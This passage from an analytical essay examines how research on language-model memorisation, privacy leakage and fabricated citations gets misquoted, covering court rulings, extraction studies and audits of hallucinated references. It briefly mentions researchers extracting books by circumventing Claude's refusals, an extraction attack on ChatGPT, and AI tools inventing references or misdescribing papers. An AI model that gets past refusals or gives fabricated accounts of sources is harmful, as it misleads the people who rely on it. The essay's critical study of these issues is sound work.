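In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich case mentioned earlier, the German music rights society GEMA had obtained the lyrics of nine songs from ChatGPT with simple prompts. The court relied on research for the general point that models can memorise training text, but it compared the outputs with the lyrics to decide whether these models had done so. This is close to what Carlini recommends, because the evidence concerned the works and the product in dispute. The November 2025 judgment was not final when the court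 issued it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. In his June 2025 ruling, the judge assumed that the model had memorised some of their works, but the authors didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. The judge held that the training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, but he did not extend this to Anthropic's library of pirated books. The parties settled later that year.

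In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also decided in June 2025, the judge ruled for Meta on fair use. The evidence was that Llama would produce no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract the text. This fits the very low coverage that Cooper and colleagues later measured for *Sandman Slim*, by the plaintiff Richard Kadrey. The judge also thought that harm to authors' sales from large numbers of AI-written books could in principle count against fair use, but that the plaintiffs had not shown such harm. The ruling did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

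Neither US ruling found that language models contain no copies of books, so citing them for that claim is a mistake. Liu and colleagues argue that both rulings depended on a lack of evidence that the models reproduced the plaintiffs' works, and that extraction results could change later rulings. This is plausible, but new evidence would have to match the facts of the case. The main results of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* do not cover Claude, and they come from models that researchers had fine-tuned. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly complete books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after the *Bartz* ruling and by circumventing the model's refusals.

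Liu and colleagues point out that a British court can't hear a claim about copying that took place only in the United States. But if the model itself contains copies and is available in Britain, a British court could hear a claim about those copies. Proof of memorisation could therefore matter more in a country where the developer did no training.

### From a few megabytes to a gigabyte

A finding can also change as people summarise it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that researchers spent $200 to extract just over 10,000 examples of training data from ChatGPT. Only several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters, so together they come to roughly ten megabytes at most. The gigabyte mentioned earlier is the researchers' guess at how much ChatGPT had memorised in total, because they had too few examples from it for a reliable statistical estimate.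 A reader of news reports about the 2023 attack could easily conclude that they extracted the whole gigabyte for $200.

The paper's abstract is less precise than its main text. It states that an attacker can extract "gigabytes" of training data from a list of models that includes ChatGPT, without mentioning that the figure for ChatGPT is an extrapolation. The researchers are clearer in their web summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, where they report extracting several megabytes for about $200 and estimate that someone could extract about a gigabyte by spending more.

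SC Media's *What can you get for $200?* repeats the figure of several megabytes but changes the estimate to "several gigabytes". It also calls the method a prompt injection attack, which usually means hiding instructions in material a model reads, but the researchers only sent ChatGPT an unusual request. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* makes a much smaller change: it gives the amount of text used for comparison as ten terabytes instead of nine.

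Both the web summary and SC Media's article state that extracting a gigabyte would cost more than $200. Leaving out that condition turns the figures into "a gigabyte for $200", about a hundred times what the researchers obtained. Even at a constant price per megabyte, a gigabyte would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and probably more, because an attacker finds fewer new passages as the extraction goes on.

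### Common claims and the papers behind them

The table applies the same questions to eight claims that go beyond the evidence people may cite for them.

| Claim | Paper often cited | What it shows | What the claim would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots give out strangers' private details. | *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* | In 2023, an attack made GPT-3.5 Turbo output the personal details of dozens of people. | A representative sample of ordinary conversations with current chatbots, with any details traced to the training data |
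| Language models memorise almost nothing. | Carlini and colleagues, on GPT-2 | Researchers confirmed 604 memorised samples among the 1,800 they checked, which is a lower bound for one old model. | A random sample of the training data of the model in question, tested with sampling as well as greedy decoding |
| Each new model leaks more than the last. | Carlini and colleagues, on GPT-Neo | Among models trained on the same data, larger ones reproduced more of it. | The same test on successive products, with their refusals and filters in place |
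| Chatbots can reproduce any book they trained on. | Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four very famous books almost completely, after researchers had circumvented its refusals. | A random sample of books from the training data, tested on several current chatbots |
| Larger models are less truthful. | Lin and colleagues | In 2021, the largest models generally repeated popular misconceptions most often. | Unpublished questions on many subjects, put to current models that differ only in size |
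| Chatbots give false answers a third of the time. | NewsGuard, August 2025 | Chatbots repeated the falsehood in 35% of answers to prompts about known false claims. | Error rates for a representative sample of real questions |
| AI propaganda changes minds as effectively as human propaganda. | Goldstein and colleagues | Immediately after reading, people agreed with GPT-3's articles almost as often as with the originals. | A comparison among people who choose what they read, with a second survey months later |
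| AI misinformation has no effect on elections. | Kapoor and Narayanan | Half of the 78 known uses of AI in the 2024 elections involved no intent to deceive. | A comparison of exposed and unexposed voters, large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter |

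## How citation habits shape the evidence

Readers can form a mistaken view of privacy leakage and misinformation in language models even if most of the papers are sound, because researchers also choose which problems to study and which papers to cite, and those choices affect what readers believe.

### What a count of privacy papers can show

Mireshghallah and Li argue that privacy researchers concentrate on the wrong problems. As evidence, they collected papers published between 2016 and 2025 at eight leading conferences, three on computer security, three on machine learning and two on language processing. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to pick out 1,322 papers on AI privacy and assign each to one of the five kinds of privacy incident.

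| Kind of incident | Share | Papers (approx.) | Topics that count towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | 48.4% | 640 | Extraction, membership inference, theft of models, differential privacy, making models forget data |
| Direct leakage of users' chats | 43.6% | 576 | Training without collecting data centrally, computing on encrypted data, running models on users' own devices |
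| Inference of private traits | 5.8% | 77 | Working out where a photo was taken, profiling users |
| Leakage through context and agents | 2.0% | 26 | Hidden instructions, leaks from retrieved documents |
| Gathering of public facts | 0.2% | 3 | Extracting personal information from public data |

The researchers checked GPT-4.1's work on samples of 50 papers. They agreed with at least 96% of its decisions about which papers to include and with 96% of its classifications. That is accurate enough for the two large categories, but a 4% error rate would put about 53 papers in the wrong category. The two smallest categories contain only about 29 papers combined, so the estimated shares of those two are very rough.

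The categories are also broader than their names imply. The sample covers deep learning in general and starts years before ChatGPT, so the 48.4% is not the share of papers about language models repeating their training data. Much of the 43.6% concerns encryption and decentralised training, which Mireshghallah and Li consider a poor fit for today's centralised chatbots. If they are right, researchers pay even less attention to how chats become public than the table suggests.

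The number of papers on a risk doesn't measure the risk. Researchers may write many papers about one problem because it is easy to test, and few about another because the remedy is ordinary computer security. Mireshghallah and Li explain the pattern mainly by the large research communities that have grown up around particular techniques. To show that research effort is out of proportion to harm, they would also need to estimate the harm in each category, but they offer only individual incidents. The choice of conferences also affects the counts. The three smallest categories make up 4.4% of the papers at machine-learning conferences but 20% at language-processing ones, and the sample includes no conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers study how people use these products.

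Mireshghallah and Li write that studies have shown the exact repetition of pre-training data "not to pose significant privacy, security, or copyright risks", but the GPT-2 study they cite, by Carlini and colleagues, doesn't support that claim. The study extracted private individuals' contact details, and its count was a lower bound. It does support the narrower point that rarely repeated text is harder to extract. The risk may still be small, but a reader would need other evidence to conclude that.

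### How often citations misstate their sources

Researchers in medicine have audited citations since the 1980s. They take a sample of citations, read each source and judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. One early audit found papers that said people with a certain memory disorder have an intact immediate memory, but cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. A minor error is a wrong detail, such as "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

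*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 audits of quotation accuracy and estimated that 25.4% of references had an error, with major errors in 11.9%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 audits covering about 32,000 citations and found errors in 16.9%, about half of them major.

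The apparent improvement comes from a change in how the error rate was calculated. The earlier analysis mostly divided the number of errors by the number of works in the reference list. The update divided by the number of citations in the text, which is larger because authors cite each work about 1.6 times on average. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older audits in the same way, the error rate was 17.0%, and they found no trend over time.

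Rates vary widely between audits, and a new audit of the same kind could be expected to find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%. Both analyses cover only medicine, and their rates may not apply to papers on AI risks. The audits of AI papers described below checked whether cited works exist, not whether they support the claims attributed to them, so it is uncertain how often papers on AI risks misstate their sources.

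Even a moderate error rate matters when authors cite each other instead of the original study. Suppose that each link in a chain of citations misstates its source 15% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a three-link chain contains no error is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

or 61%. At the 8% rate of major errors in medicine, it would be 78%. Real errors are probably not independent, because an author who wants support for a claim may choose the most convenient wording at every step. An author who goes back to the original study, on the other hand, can correct all the earlier errors at once.

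### How a conjecture becomes an accepted fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how citation errors affected one medical claim. Many papers stated that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

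Four papers with experimental data supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. All four came from one laboratory, as did two of the other six. Later authors mostly left out the critical results, although nobody had refuted them.

Some authors cited a critical result as if it were supportive. One experiment found no sign of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients and found it in only a few fibres of the other two, yet three later papers cited the experiment as confirmation. Other authors cited a suggestion as a finding. An early paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it for the claim that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this point about timing, nine were to papers that didn't mention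 timing.

Review articles then spread the claim. Greenberg counted every chain of supportive citations linking one paper to another, and 95% of these chains passed through four reviews by one research group. The reviews contained no new data on the question.

Greenberg studied only one claim, which he chose because it was important and widely accepted, so his study shows how citation can create unearned confidence but not how often it does. He also did not show that the claim is false. In a simulation, he gave critical papers the same chance of being cited as supportive ones. Five of the six critical papers then became leading papers in the network, which suggests that selective citation was a large part of the problem.

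Misreporting can begin in the original paper. In the discussion section of *GhostCite*, a study of citations in computing, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write that participants in their user study "inserted invalid citations at significantly higher rates" when they used AI assistance. But the user study was a survey that asked 94 researchers about their habits, and it didn't observe anyone inserting a citation. Anyone who cites the discussion without reading the methods will mistakenly report the survey as an experiment.

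### How many references are fabricated

Several teams counted invented references in 2026, using quite different methods. Xu and colleagues searched databases and the web for 2.2 million references from eight AI and security conferences. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the 2,530 that had no good match.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. As a baseline, they measured the share of references without a match before chatbots became common, then counted the later excess as hallucinated.

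Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report an analysis by *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells a citation checker. The company's tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the top 100. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, using AI to separate fabricated references from differences in formatting.

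| Source | What the rate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Papers with at least one invalid reference | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Zhao and colleagues | References without a match, above the earlier baseline, in August 2025 | 0.21% to 0.39% in three collections and 1.91% in SSRN, a server for social science and law |
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications with at least one invalid reference | 65 of about 4,000 (1.6%) in 2025 |
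| Retraction Watch, on Topaz and colleagues | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

The three audits that tracked the rate of hallucinated references over time all found a steep rise, so the increase is well supported, but the level is much less certain. A share of references can't be compared directly with a share of papers, because one paper may contain 50 references. Results differ widely even when the unit is the same. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The smallest increase is about nine times the 2025 rate that Topaz and colleagues reported. Differences between fields explain some of the gap, but definitions probably matter too, since Topaz and colleagues tried to exclude references that were merely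 badly formatted.

Some invalid references have causes other than AI. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of the conference papers had an invalid reference in every year from 2020 to 2024, including the years before ChatGPT. If the earlier average had continued, about 130 of the roughly 235 affected papers in 2025 would have had an invalid reference anyway.

Similar care applies to the best-known figure from the *Nature* analysis, more than 110,000 publications with invalid references. Naddaf and Quill calculated it by applying the rate of 65 in 4,000 to about seven million publications. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 86,000 to 141,000. The journalists checked only the 100 most suspicious publications, so the real number could be higher. But they had no comparison with earlier years, so the estimate covers invalid references from any cause.

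Zhao and colleagues make such a comparison and estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across their four collections. The estimate assumes that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. It also counts all additional failed matches as hallucinations, even if they have another cause, such as more citations of very new papers that databases haven't yet indexed. Fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, which supports their interpretation.

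### Why a failed match is not proof

A reference can be real even if a program finds no match for it. Assistants in the *GhostCite* study checked the 2,530 references that the program had failed to match and found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites, software and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Of these, 136 were real works cited with wrong details, and nobody could trace the other 603, which made up 24% of the unmatched references.

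Wrong details can spread the same way wrong claims do. Sixteen papers gave the same incorrect title for a real paper on AugMix, a technique for training image classifiers. Xu and colleagues found that the citation button on OpenReview, a peer-review website, supplied that title. In their survey, 41.5% of researchers admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

A much larger error came from a program that misread the references. In January 2026, *The 17% Gap* reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The corrected version from November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), withdraws the figure. The original program had lost some of the spaces when it read the references from PDF files, so a paper's digital identifier ran into the words after it and the combined string matched nothing.

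None of the 939 references that the program had flagged was a fabrication. The new audit automatically confirmed 652 of them as real works, and another 208 matched no reference and were probably pieces of tables or captions. The program had failed to read any references from 16 of the papers, and those papers contained most of the fabrications that the new audit found.

For that audit, İlter read the references from the authors' original files and checked the doubtful ones by hand. Thirteen of the 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. The reported 95% interval of 0.08% to 0.25% is probably too narrow, because it treats the references as independent, but 11 of the 13 fabricated ones were in two papers. Another set of 50 surveys could easily give a different rate.

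A fabricated citation can also partly match a real paper. Nine of the 13 fabrications mixed real and invented details. One gave the correct identifier of a well-known paper with invented authors and an altered title, so a program that checked only the identifier would have accepted it.

To establish that a reference is fabricated, a checker has to search for the title and authors separately, look through the contents of the journal or conference it names, and rule out a real work cited incorrectly. Even then, the cause may be unclear. For example, a security paper published in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, cited a 2021 conference paper that doesn't appear in that conference's proceedings.

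In May 2026, arXiv, the main server for unreviewed papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated references. The Next Web calls it the first formal penalty of its kind by a major preprint platform. After the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a reputable outlet had accepted them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The server's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation".

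A high threshold protects authors from errors like those behind the 17%, but it will let many fabrications through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references passed arXiv's checks before the new policy. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through peer review and into journals, where 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

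### How AI tools choose and describe papers

AI writing tools can distort a field's literature even when every reference they suggest is real. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which language models favoured highly cited papers even more than human authors do. In the *GhostCite* tests, the references that models repeated most consistently were also to famous papers.

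Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in published work. When a hallucinated reference named a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also tended to be by prominent authors, and this matters more because genuine references far outnumber hallucinated ones.

Inexperience may be part of the explanation, along with AI. On arXiv, researchers whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than those in the comparison group, and newcomers may cite famous work because they know little else. The comparison of genuine references accounted for the date, the field and the length of the reference list, but apparently not for the authors' experience.

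*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that surveys written by AI often miss influential papers and cite obscure ones too much. Both claims could be true, since a model that suggests a few references from memory may behave differently from one that assembles a whole survey from search results. The evidence that models favor famous work is stronger because it includes large-scale direct measurements.

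Keeping only the references that several models agree on filters out fabrications, but it could strengthen the preference for well-known papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that, among 69,557 references from ten models, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models agreed on a reference. Models are most likely to agree on papers that appear often in all of their training data, so a researcher who relies on this filter may discard real but little-known work along with the fabrications.

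AI tools also misdescribe real papers. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether AI systems can tell if a research question has already been studied. The systems were given a set of papers and described some as near matches to the question. Independent checks rejected 26 of these 38 descriptions (68%). With so few cases, the interval runs from 38% to 100%. If the pattern holds, a researcher who trusts these descriptions could drop a question that nobody has answered.

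### Old results cited as current

AI models change faster than the papers about them. Mireshghallah and Li, writing in September 2025, cite "recent" research in which GPT-4 inappropriately reveals private information 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. The research dates from 2023, and OpenAI had since replaced the model behind ChatGPT. The present tense makes the result sound as if it applied to the ChatGPT that readers were using in 2025.

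Naming the model helps readers judge how current a finding is. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* repeats a finding that 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were fabricated, so readers can at least see how old the models are. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* says only that strong models "like ChatGPT" sometimes produce fake references, with no version or date to help readers tell whether the claim is outdated.

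Newer models may not do better, either. Xu and colleagues measured a fabrication rate of 50.9% for GPT-5, nearly three times the earlier figure for GPT-4. This doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse, because they asked for 10 to 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science, which may be much harder than the task in the older study. To measure the change, researchers would need to give both models the same test.

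Their own results are now ageing as well. The 13 models they tested came out between December 2024 and September 2025. When asked whether 100 references were valid, they were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. In the November 2026 test of near matches, AI systems that checked their own descriptions of papers rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Judging a description is a different task from judging whether a reference exists, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress. But the newer result is a good reason not to cite the older one as proof that today's systems can't check citations.

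These examples show that old results are cited as if they were current, but not how often this happens. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to sample recent papers and check which model each cited result came from. AI writing tools could make the problem more common. Papers take time to collect citations, so a tool that favours highly cited work will tend to recommend tests of older models.
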